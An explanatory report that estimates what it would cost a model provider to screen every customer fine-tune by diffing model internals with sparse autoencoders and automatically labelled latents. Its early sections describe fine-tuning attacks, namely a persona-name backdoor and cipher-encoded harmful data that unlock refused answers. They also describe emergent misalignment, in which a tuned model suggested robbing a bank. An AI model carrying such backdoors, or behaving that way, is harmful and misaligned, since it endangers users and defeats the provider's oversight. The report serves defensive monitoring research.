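# What it would cost to screen every customer fine-tune by model diffing

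## Screening a customer's fine-tuned model, and how the cost is counted

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a language model to a narrower task, such as writing medical notes in one hospital's format. A provider that keeps its model closed does not let customers download the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Customers instead use hosted fine-tuning, in which they upload training material, the provider trains a copy of the model on it, and they pay to use that copy over the internet. A customer run is one fine-tuning job together with the model it produces, and the base model is the provider's model before that job.

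Some customers' fine-tuning runs produce models that the provider would not knowingly sell. The tuned model may answer requests that the base model refuses, or behave badly on subjects absent from the customer's data. One way to look for such damage is model diffing, which in practice means comparing the model's internals before and after fine-tuning. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, describe it as the study of the mechanistic changes that fine-tuning introduces. A provider could do this for every customer run, but no provider is known to have published what it would cost, so any estimate has to start from published research and stated assumptions.

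### How tuning works, and how it goes wrong

In supervised tuning, the customer uploads a file of conversations, each with the reply the customer wants. The sample file in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* teaches a chatbot to be sarcastic. In one example, a user asks for the largest planet, and the desired reply is Jupiter, followed by a sarcastic remark. Training adjusts the model to make such replies more probable. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which keeps the large weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to them. This makes jobs faster and cheaper, and they take minutes to hours.

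For reinforcement tuning, the customer supplies problems and a grader, which is code or another language model that scores replies. The customer doesn't need to supply example answers. According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, training repeats a cycle in which the model writes attempts at each problem, the grader scores them, and the training program uses the scores to update the weights.

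In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight attacks that a provider would not catch by reading the uploaded file, because each example looks harmless on its own. In an attack that Qi and colleagues devised in 2023, the examples give the model a new name, Absolutely Obedient Agent, and show it carrying out innocent tasks. An attacker who later addresses the model by that name gets answers to dangerous questions as well. The attack needs only ten examples, which is also the minimum Microsoft accepts in a file. Microsoft tells customers in its guide that so few examples will not noticeably influence the model's responses.

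Another attack teaches the model a cipher. All the harmful lines in the training file are encoded, so the tuned model refuses a plain request for bomb instructions but answers the same request when it is encoded. Reading the file or running a simple test on the finished model would miss this. The provider would have to guess the cipher, the trigger phrase or the special name before the damage appeared in the model's replies. Comparing the models' internals is attractive because it might detect the change without the key, but the method doesn't guarantee this, so it would need testing.

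A customer doesn't have to be an attacker to produce an unsafe model. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, and fine-tuning on bad data in one narrow area can make a model misaligned well beyond that area, an effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o was trained on wrong car-maintenance advice and then suggested robbing a bank to a user short of money. OpenAI got a similar result when it used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect information or vulnerable code. Misalignment spread well beyond the task, most strongly in a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful queries. A filter on the training data would miss this kind of fault, because the problems a customer uploads for reinforcement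 learning can be entirely ordinary and the fault is in the grader.

### Which closed models customers can still tune

OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning business, which is the largest change of 2026. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it cut off those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will not be able to start fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each, along with all tuned versions of these models.

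In late November 2026 OpenAI still listed two models for tuning. Training costs $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) on GPT-4.1 and $5 on GPT-4.1 mini. One pass over a file of 1,000 examples at 500 tokens each therefore costs $12.50 on the larger model, a useful comparison for the price of any screen. OpenAI no longer lists reinforcement tuning. In August it still offered this on the reasoning model o4-mini for $100 an hour, but the model shut down on 23 October, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

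Customers can tune OpenAI's models for longer through Microsoft, which sells them on its Foundry platform. In May 2026 Microsoft's guide listed supervised tuning for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and reinforcement tuning for o4-mini. At the end of that month Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement tuning of GPT-5 out of preview, but only for customers it approves. Microsoft has committed to allowing training on GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027, and tuned copies can run until 14 October 2027. Tessl (2026), a software vendor, reports that Google still offers tuning of its Gemini models through Vertex AI, and that customers can tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Tessl's account is second-hand and does not specify model versions or prices.

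The total number of fine-tuning jobs is not public. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, gives the closest thing to a count. It reports that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of those two models. These figures measure use of the finished models and can't be converted into a number of jobs, because a customer might tune once and send a billion tokens through the result, or tune every night.

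### What a diff compares

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. The length of this list is the activation width. People can rarely interpret a single activation, because the model spreads each concept over many of them and reuses each one for other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the list in more readable terms. It has a dictionary of directions, often far more of them than there are numbers in the activation, and it describes each activation as a weighted sum of a few:

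activation ≈ constant + f₁ × direction₁ + f₂ × direction₂ + …

Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and f is how strongly that latent is active on a given token. Almost every f is zero. Training the autoencoder adjusts the directions so that the sum comes as close as possible to the original activation while few latents are active at once. Many of the resulting latents respond to something nameable, such as quotations from morally dubious characters, and a language model can write a short label for each from the passages that activate it.

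With a dictionary in hand, a diff takes four steps.

1. Run the same prompts through the base model and the tuned model, and record the activations of both at a chosen layer.
2. Encode both sets with the sparse autoencoder, which gives the strength of every latent on every token.
3. Average each latent's strength over all tokens, and subtract the base model's average from the tuned model's.
4. Rank the latents by the size of the difference.

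The top of the ranking lists the latents that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened most. A program can raise a flag if a latent already linked to bad behavior has risen past some threshold, but this only works if we know in advance which latents matter. Alternatively, the program can pass the top entries and their labels to a language model or a person to judge. This requires more reading but can in principle find something nobody anticipated.

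The cost depends almost entirely on where the dictionary comes from. A provider that trains one on the base model can reuse it for every customer and pay for it only once. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o and found latents whose increased activation distinguished the misaligned models. When Dumas and colleagues tried a base-model dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, they found nothing they could interpret. They were comparing the base model with its chat version, a much bigger change than most customers make, and they list that as one possible reason. Their dictionary may also have been too small or too briefly trained. The two results don't settle whether reuse works in general.

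The alternative is to train a dictionary on the tuned model's activations too. A crosscoder learns one list of latents for both models but gives each latent a separate direction in each model, so a concept that only the tuned model has should have a direction of almost zero length in the base model. A simpler variant trains a sparse autoencoder directly on the differences between the two sets of activations. Dumas and colleagues added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions moved towards the chat model's own. The autoencoder trained on differences closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. A new dictionary can therefore capture much of what changed, at least in a small model after heavy tuning, but the provider has to train one for every customer.

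### The cost formula and the example provider

One formula covers a method of either kind:

**cost per run = fixed cost / number of runs + marginal cost + share flagged × cost of review**

Fixed cost is money the provider spends once per base model, above all on training and labelling a shared dictionary. Marginal cost recurs with every customer run. The last term is there because somebody has to look at the runs that a screen flags, and most of those may be harmless. The share flagged depends on three rates:

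share flagged = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Prevalence is the share of customer runs that are harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful runs that the screen flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags.

Suppose a screen has a fixed cost of $1 million spread over 100,000 runs, or $10 a run, and a marginal cost of $2. One run in a thousand is harmful, and the screen catches half of these and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. It therefore flags 1.05% of all runs. At $100 a review, reviews add $1.05 a run, nearly all of it spent on harmless runs, and the total is $13.05. The formula leaves out the harm from runs the screen misses and the time customers spend waiting. A cheap screen that catches nothing would score very well on it, so detection and delay need to be reported alongside the cost.

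Applying the formula to real methods requires knowing the provider's size, and no real provider publishes enough information. The figures below therefore describe an invented company, called the example provider, and do not estimate any actual firm.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Active parameters (weights used on each token) | 200 billion |
| Activation width | 12,288 |
| Useful computation per accelerator | 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second |
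| Price of an accelerator | $3 per hour |
| Price of language-model tokens | $2 per million input, $10 per million output |
| Customer runs | 100,000 per year |
| Prevalence | 0.1% |
| Human review of a flagged run | $100 |

An accelerator is a processor built for this kind of work, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The token prices apply when the provider uses a language model as a labeller or judge. They match what OpenAI charged in November 2026 for GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model; TecAdmin lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol on 1 December. OpenAI's cheapest current text model, GPT-6 Luna, costs a twentieth as much, so labelling could cost much less if the small model did the work well enough. The price of $3 per accelerator-hour is an assumption and doesn't come from a price list. Every computing cost scales in proportion to it, so at $6 those costs would double.

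Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 4×10¹¹ FLOP for this model. One accelerator's worth of computation processes 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.83. Encoding the activations with a dictionary of one million latents takes, for every latent, two operations per activation value. That is about 2.5×10¹⁰ FLOP per token, which adds 6% to the cost. A diff on 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each costs about 44 cents for the tuned model. The base model costs the same, but the provider pays for it only once, because it can reuse the stored result as long as the prompts stay the same.

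These sums leave out the cost of loading the tuned model into memory. OpenAI's billing guide gives an example of a reinforcement fine-tuning job in which setup, including downloading the weights, takes half an hour. If a screen tied up an eight-accelerator server for that long, the wait would cost $12, many times the price of the diff itself. A provider can avoid most of this cost by screening at the end of training, while the model is still loaded, or by keeping the base model loaded and swapping in each customer's small low-rank correction.

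The delay from a new screen can be compared with the length of the same worked job, which takes six hours. Four of those hours are billable training, at a total of $400. Safety checks take 50 minutes, 20 on the data before training and 30 on the finished model, and OpenAI does not charge for them. If other providers do the same, the provider would absorb the cost of a new screen.

The least certain number in the table is probably the 100,000 runs. If Microsoft's "hundreds of customers" means 500, each would have to tune 200 times a year to reach it. Each base model also needs its own dictionary, so a provider with several tunable models must divide its runs among them. At 1,000 runs, the $1 million of fixed cost in the earlier example is $1,000 a run instead of $10. A long-lived model lowers the fixed cost per run, since the provider can spread it over every run until the model retires. The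 GPT-4.1 version that customers tune is dated 14 April 2025, and OpenAI shuts it down 21 months after that. The prevalence of 0.1% is also a guess. At that rate, 100 runs a year are harmful and 99,900 are harmless, so each percentage point on the false-positive rate sends another 999 harmless runs to review and costs the example provider close to $100,000 a year.

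## Training the shared dictionary at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The $1 million fixed cost in the earlier example was a round number. The real figure depends partly on the cost of training a dictionary for the base model, which two companies have described doing on a large scale. Google DeepMind trained dictionaries for its Gemma models, and OpenAI trained one for GPT-4. Neither company gives a price, but both give token counts and dictionary sizes, which are enough to estimate the computation. On the example provider's assumptions, 10²² FLOP costs about $21,000.

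### Gemma Scope and its successor

In July 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024). The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, covering three points in every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. DeepMind trained several versions of each, which differ in how many latents are active at once, so the full count is over 2,000. The smallest have about 16,000 latents and the largest about a million. DeepMind trained each one on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, and saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22.5 million gigabytes) of activations to disk to do so.

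Lieberum and colleagues put the computation at over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The blog post announcing the release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The two amounts are nearly equal. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens.

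- GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2×10²³ FLOP, and 20% of that is 6.3×10²²
- Gemma 2 9B: 6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 4.3×10²³ FLOP, and 15% of that is 6.5×10²²

The example provider would pay a little over $130,000 for either total. Neither the blog's percentage nor the calculation above includes the cost of running the larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B was trained to imitate.

DeepMind followed this in December 2025 with a larger collection for Gemma 3, a family of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times as much as before, and over 1 trillion trained parameters. Neither figure converts directly into computation. If each parameter was trained on 8 billion tokens, a common figure in the first release, training 1 trillion parameters would have taken about 5×10²²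 FLOP. The token count is a guess, and the parameter count could be well over 1 trillion.

The new collection is a better guide to how large a dictionary needs to be. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents for every layer, and goes up to a million at only four depths in each model. For anyone looking for latents connected to a behaviour, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends those four depths and says 262,000 latents should suit most people. A provider screening customer runs is looking for much the same thing, although its model is likely to be much larger than any Gemma model.

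### What one layer costs

Gemma Scope is expensive because it covers so many layers. Researchers want that coverage to trace a computation from one layer to the next, but a screen can work with a dictionary for a single layer, as OpenAI's did on GPT-4o.

It first has to harvest activations, which means running text through the base model and recording the output of the chosen layer. It doesn't adjust the model's weights, and it can stop the model at that layer, so the cost is:

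**harvesting = 2 × parameters × share of layers run × tokens**

It then trains the autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder scores every latent against the activation, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents to reconstruct it. Each half is a table with one row per latent and one column per activation value, and multiplying by such a table takes 2 × width × latents operations. Training needs six multiplications of this size for every token: one to encode, one to decode, and four to work out the corrections. The cost is therefore:

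**training = 12 × width × latents × tokens**

DeepMind's timings can be used to check the factor of 12. An autoencoder with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens on eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google accelerator, running at 50.8% of their maximum speed. Google rates each chip at 123 trillion operations a second, so the batch required about 2.2×10¹³ operations. The formula gives 2.3×10¹³, assuming each activation has 3,584 values, as in Gemma 2 9B.

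The formula also gets close to the total for the whole collection. It gives about 1.2×10²² FLOP for one version of every autoencoder that Lieberum and colleagues list. Each has four or five versions on average, so the total is 5 to 6×10²² FLOP. Harvesting adds only 1% or 2%, because the models are small and DeepMind reused the same stored activations many times.

For a single dictionary of 131,000 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens from a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, harvesting the activations takes 7.2×10¹⁹ FLOP and training takes 4.5×10¹⁹. Together that is about a five-hundredth of the collection's total, and it would cost roughly $240 at the example provider's prices. At the speed DeepMind reports, training would take about a day on its eight chips.

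### OpenAI's 16 million latents

OpenAI built one very large dictionary for a much bigger model, GPT-4. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which OpenAI first made public in 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They took the activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model and fed the model text in pieces of only 64 tokens. They didn't have enough computing power to keep training until the autoencoder stopped improving.

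With so many latents, the factor of 12 gets expensive. OpenAI reduced it by writing its own kernels, the low-level routines that run on an accelerator, to take advantage of the fact that very few latents are active on any one token. The encoder still has to score all 16 million, because there is no other way to find out which are active. The decoder then needs only the directions of the active latents, perhaps a hundred of them, and can skip the rest. Most of the corrections can be skipped too, since an inactive latent contributed nothing to the output. Five of the six multiplications almost disappear, and the cost approaches:

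**training with sparse kernels = 2 × width × latents × tokens**

The sixfold saving is a theoretical limit, so a provider would probably save somewhat less. Encoding accounted for much of the computation that remained in OpenAI's version. At the largest sizes, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than the optimised one, so a provider that skips this engineering could pay even more than the factor of 12 suggests.

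Some of the money can also be wasted on latents that stop activating during training. Larger autoencoders tend to have more of these dead latents, and the encoder still scores them on every token. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without precautions. They changed how the encoder is initialized and added a training objective that reactivates dead latents, and only 7% of the 16 million were dead at the end of training.

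Even a dictionary of this size discards a lot of what the model computes. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. If a customer's fine-tuning changed something that the dictionary fails to represent, the diff would miss it.

A larger dictionary reconstructs more, but the computation needed to train it grows faster than its size. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training the dictionary grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so doubling the latents takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much computation. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy, so a size that works for Gemma may be too small for a commercial model.

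### The example provider's bill

The example provider copies the dictionary that OpenAI later trained for GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used 2.1 million latents at the model's middle layer and trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pre-training text. The 40 billion tokens in the calculation below come from the GPT-4 autoencoder. For the example provider's model, the sums are:

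- harvesting: 2 × 200 billion × ½ × 40 billion = 8.0×10²¹ FLOP
- training with sparse kernels: 2 × 12,288 × 2.1 million × 40 billion = 2.1×10²¹ FLOP
- training without them: 12 × 12,288 × 2.1 million × 40 billion = 1.2×10²² FLOP

Training the shared dictionary takes a total of 1×10²² to 2×10²² FLOP and costs $21,000 to $42,000, or less than 50 cents per fine-tuning run if the provider spreads the cost over 100,000 runs. It takes 7,000 to 14,000 accelerator-hours, or five to nine days on 64 accelerators. Customers wouldn't have to wait for it if the dictionary is ready before the provider opens the base model for fine-tuning.

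The next table shows the same calculation for two other dictionaries, one with the 262,000 latents DeepMind recommends and one as large and as deep in the model as the GPT-4 autoencoder. All three calculations use 40 billion tokens.

| Latents | Share of layers run | Harvesting | Training, with and without sparse kernels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262,000 | one half | $16,700 | $500 to $3,200 | $17,200 to $19,900 |
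| 2.1 million | one half | $16,700 | $4,300 to $25,800 | $21,000 to $42,500 |
| 16 million | five-sixths | $27,800 | $32,800 to $196,600 | $60,600 to $224,400 |

Harvesting costs the same whatever the size of the dictionary, so a provider with a large model saves little by choosing a small dictionary unless it also trains on fewer tokens. It may well be able to, since DeepMind used 16 billion tokens for a million latents, and OpenAI's scaling rule implies about 25 billion for twice as many. At 25 billion tokens, the bill for 2.1 million latents would fall to between $13,000 and $27,000. I wouldn't count on this saving, though, because the 16 billion figure comes from much smaller models.

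The hardware also has to hold the dictionary in memory during training. Its two tables, each 12,288 × 2.1 million numbers, contain about 52 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the language model uses on each token. At 16 bits per number they fill 103 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte accelerator can hold, and training needs several times that to store the gradients and the optimizer's running averages as well. The provider therefore has to split the autoencoder across many accelerators, as OpenAI did with its largest one, and needs engineers who can do that efficiently.

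### What the bill leaves out

The $21,000 to $42,000 covers one dictionary that works on the first attempt. DeepMind's four or five versions of each autoencoder are a more realistic guide, because it is hard to know in advance how many latents should be active at once. OpenAI tested learning rates on small autoencoders and extrapolated to the large ones, which is cheaper, but the extrapolation can be wrong. A provider that trains five versions in parallel on the same stream of activations pays for harvesting only once and spends about $38,000 in total with sparse kernels, or $146,000 without them. If a run fails and must restart, the provider pays for harvesting again unless it saved the activations.

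DeepMind used about 100 tebibytes (110,000 gigabytes) of disk space to store 8 billion tokens of activations from one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, at four bytes per value. The example provider has five times as many tokens, and its activations are more than three times as wide. At two bytes per value, it would need 40 billion × 12,288 × 2 bytes, or just under a petabyte. At DeepMind's four bytes, it would need about two petabytes.

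Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs less than a tenth as much as generating them again, but this depends on the price of storage. If the example provider rents disk space at an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, a petabyte costs about $20,000 a month, more than the $16,700 it would pay to harvest the activations again. Storage could still be less expensive for a company with its own cheap disks. It made sense for DeepMind, which trained thousands of autoencoders and wanted to retrain them at will. Lieberum and colleagues say that generating activations during training is better when the settings are known beforehand, and a provider that needs one dictionary is closer to that situation.

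Staff probably cost more than the computing. The Gemma Scope paper has ten authors and OpenAI's has nine, though the number of authors is a poor measure of hours worked. If the example provider needs two engineers for six months, and each costs $500,000 a year including overheads, that adds $500,000, at least ten times the computing bill for a single dictionary. Later dictionaries should take much less of the engineers' time, since the code and most of the settings can be reused.

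A provider would also have to pay for a dictionary for each new base model, although one for a smaller model such as GPT-4.1 mini would cost less. McDougall and colleagues used a shortcut that could help when two models are closely related. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, they started from the dictionaries they had already trained on the pre-trained versions, and continued training on conversations in which the chat models answered real users' prompts. Earlier work at DeepMind had suggested that most latents carry over between the pre-trained and chat versions. A provider could use the same shortcut after a minor update to a base model. If the new model was trained from scratch, the provider would probably have to train a new dictionary from scratch too, because there is no reason to expect the model's activations to line up with those of its predecessor.

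### Cheaper ways to train

One way to save money is to train the autoencoder with less precise numbers. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire tested eleven ways of doing this for Goodfire, an interpretability company, on one layer each of two small models. Storing the autoencoder's weights with 16 bits instead of 32 did no measurable harm. Problems arose when 8 bits were used for the optimiser, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past corrections. The autoencoder still did as well as before on a standard benchmark of 113 tasks, but on Gemma 2 2B its reconstruction of some unusually large activations was 23 times worse. Rounding the averages up or down at random, with the odds set by the exact value, reduced that to about twice as bad and took 1.6% more time.

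A provider that adopts this recipe should test it on both rare and average inputs, since a screen has to notice unusual behaviour. The savings are worthwhile, because at 262,000 latents the 8-bit version used less than half the memory and ran 1.4 times as fast. Goodfire also trained an autoencoder with just over a million latents on a single Nvidia H100, with Gemma 2 2B loaded on the same chip. Each batch of 4,096 tokens took 0.78 seconds. At that speed, 16 billion tokens would take 850 hours and cost about $2,500 at $3 an hour, including harvesting. Goodfire ran only 200 steps at this size and measured quality only up to 524,000 latents, so the quality of a fully trained million-latent version is not yet known.

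The same timing suggests that the training speed assumed for the example provider is optimistic. By the formula for training without sparse kernels, each batch took about 1.2×10¹⁴ operations, so the H100 did 1.5×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, compared with the 4×10¹⁴ assumed for the example provider. At Goodfire's speed, the provider's cost of training without sparse kernels would rise from $25,800 to about $68,000, and its total cost to about $85,000. Goodfire gave up speed to fit everything in one chip's memory, so a provider with many accelerators should do better.

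Cheaper training doesn't reduce the cost of harvesting, which is four-fifths of the bill when the provider uses sparse kernels. Even if training the autoencoder were free, the example provider would still pay $16,700. To pay less, it would have to use fewer tokens or an earlier layer, and either could make the dictionary worse at finding what fine-tuning changed. DeepMind has also made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, so further savings may have to come from elsewhere.

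Much smaller dictionaries cost almost nothing to train. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes, as a baseline, autoencoders that each took a few seconds to train on one A6000, a workstation graphics card. They were trained on a small sample of base-model activations and had only 256 latents each, far fewer than the 3,584 to 4,096 values in each activation. A dictionary that small can't have a separate entry for each of millions of concepts, but a provider could afford to train a new one for every customer.

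## Labelling the dictionary's latents automatically

Once the example provider has trained its dictionary, it has 2.1 million numbered latents and no descriptions for them. A diff might show that latent 1,204,377 rose more than any other, but without a description, that doesn't help anyone decide whether the customer's model is safe to release. Nobody can write millions of descriptions by hand, so researchers use a language model to write them.

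### Writing and testing a label

Much of the later work builds on a method from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe its three steps in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

1. Run a large sample of text through the model and the autoencoder, and record where each latent is active.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages that activate a given latent, with the active tokens marked, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
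3. Give this description to a judge, which is also a language model, together with new passages, and ask which of them activate the latent. The share it gets right is the label's score.

The third step is called detection. If the label is "words related to American football positions", the judge should pick a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

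The simplest choice for the second step is to use the passages that activate the latent most, but the resulting labels can be too narrow. One latent's top passages were all about buffers that separate or protect things, and the label written from them scored only 74% because the latent was also active on "buff" and "Buffy". A label written from a wider range of passages scored 93%. For another latent, the wider range produced a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 54%, little better than guessing, while the label from the top passages, which were plainly about food, scored 89%.

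Finding examples of rare latents takes a lot of text. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, and about another 15% were active 200 times or fewer. A dictionary of 2.1 million latents would need a much larger sample. Running a billion tokens through half of the example provider's model and then the dictionary would cost about $520.

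### Why scoring can cost more than labelling

The language model writes a label in one request. Testing the label on 100 passages, five at a time, takes the judge 20 requests, each of which repeats the same instructions and worked examples. That comes to about 17,000 input tokens per latent, of which 12,000 are repetition.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling costs $200 per million latents, and that detection scoring costs $588 per 100,000 latents with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, or $5,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scoring with Llama would cost 29 times as much per latent as labelling, but the two estimates can't be using the same token price. At the price implied for scoring, $200 per million latents would buy fewer than 600 tokens per latent, and the 40 passages alone take 1,280. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*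 (2025) is a better guide. It reports the actual cost for 540 latents, which was $5 for the labels and $45 for two tests of 100 passages each.

An older scoring method, simulation, has the judge predict how strongly the latent responds to every token. It costs 6 to 32 times as much as detection with the same judge. The cheapest method uses a small model to measure how similar the label is to each passage. It costs $50 per 100,000 latents, but its scores agreed much less with human ratings.

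The price also depends on how many passages the judge reads. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that scoring with five passages cost slightly less than labelling. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses 14. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 150, including as many as 50 in which a similar latent is active and the one being tested is not. Those passages make the test harder, since a vague label will often fit both latents.

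### Newer ways to write labels

Small models have made basic labels very cheap. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) used GPT-4o mini to label a latent for $0.0002 in about seven seconds. They then had an agent test the label on passages of its own and rewrite it up to four times. This took three minutes and cost $0.006. One latent was first labelled as being about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that it responded to informal French.

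The evidence that rewriting helps in general is weaker. On Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's seven measures, a rewritten label ranked first for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on the model that wrote it. But each original label was ranked against four rewritten ones, so a rewritten label would come first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good.

A provider can also label latents without using passages. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to describe a latent when its direction was added to the model's own activations. The descriptions agreed with existing labels for 52% and 56% of latents in two general samples, and for 80.5% in a sample of latents that the dictionary's training favours. The trained model also worked on a second dictionary for the same layer without further training, so the method could suit a provider that trains many dictionaries.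 The existing labels came from the passage method and can be wrong, so agreement doesn't prove that a description is correct. Those labels had also passed a quality filter, and agreement may be lower for latents that are harder to describe.

### The example provider's labelling bill

If each label takes 3,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the example provider would pay $0.006 for input and $0.001 for output, or $0.007 per latent. Labelling all 2.1 million latents would then cost $14,700. Testing every label on 100 passages would add about $76,000, but the provider could instead test a random sample of 1,000 labels for $36, which is enough to estimate the average quality. GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much, so using it to label every latent would cost $735, and using it to test every label would cost about $3,800.

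A single diff needs far fewer labels. If it keeps the 1,000 latents that changed most, as OpenAI's diff on GPT-4o did, labelling them costs $7. The table compares the options' costs for 100,000 runs on one base model, excluding scoring.

| Approach | Labels written | Total cost | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the whole dictionary once | 2.1 million | $14,700 | $0.15 |
| Label the top 1,000 latents afresh for every run | 100 million | $700,000 | $7.00 |
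| Label on demand and store the results | at most 2.1 million | at most $14,700 | at most $0.15 |
| Label a watch list of ten latents | 10 | $0.07 | almost nothing |

For the first 2,100 runs, labelling latents afresh each time is cheaper than labelling the whole dictionary. After that, it is more expensive. Labelling latents as they come up and storing the results is better at any volume, because the provider never pays to label the same latent twice, and many latents may never rank high enough to need a label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, works this way. It shows a latent's existing labels and a button for requesting a new one.

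To label latents on demand, the provider has to keep the example passages for every latent. Forty passages of 32 tokens for each of 2.1 million latents take up about 11 gigabytes, which is trivial compared with the activations. If each label takes seven seconds and the provider sends 100 requests at a time, 1,000 labels take a little over a minute. A provider that trains a new dictionary for every customer can't reuse stored labels, because each dictionary has its own latents, so it would pay the $7 every time.

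### How accurate the labels are

For the Gemma 2 9B dictionary, Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 74% or 76%, depending on which text they used. Randomly assigned labels scored 51%. The typical label is informative but far from reliable, and a quarter of the labels scored below 63% or 67%, again depending on the text. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, wrote these labels. A stronger model may not help much, because labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher, and labels written by a human scored similarly.

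The judge seems to be less of a problem than the choice of test passages. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train autoencoders, reports that GPT-5-mini's judgements matched human judgements 97.3% of the time. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored the same latents repeatedly on fresh random passages from the same collection of text. Lasting differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other. The ten best-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as chance would predict. Average scores were much steadier, so a provider can use them to judge a whole dictionary, but it shouldn't rely on one cheap test to decide which individual labels to trust.

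A label can also score highly while fitting more than one latent. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 hand-labelled latents and found that 82% shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 of them. The sample leans heavily towards grammar and mixes two models and many layers, so the rate in a single dictionary could be quite different. McCann proposes testing whether a judge can use a label to tell a latent from its closest neighbours, and estimates that this costs 32 times as much as an ordinary score. That estimate seems to count an ordinary score as one request, but Paulo and colleagues' detection test takes 20 requests and the new test takes 64, so the difference may be closer to threefold.

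### What a bad label does to a screen

Some wrong labels make a harmless change look suspicious. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that picks out text about Italy almost perfectly, but whose automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If a customer tuned a model on Italian recipes, this latent would probably become more active, and a judge reading the label would see a change that the recipes didn't seem to explain. If labels were stored, the mistake would recur for every customer with Italian data until somebody corrected the label.

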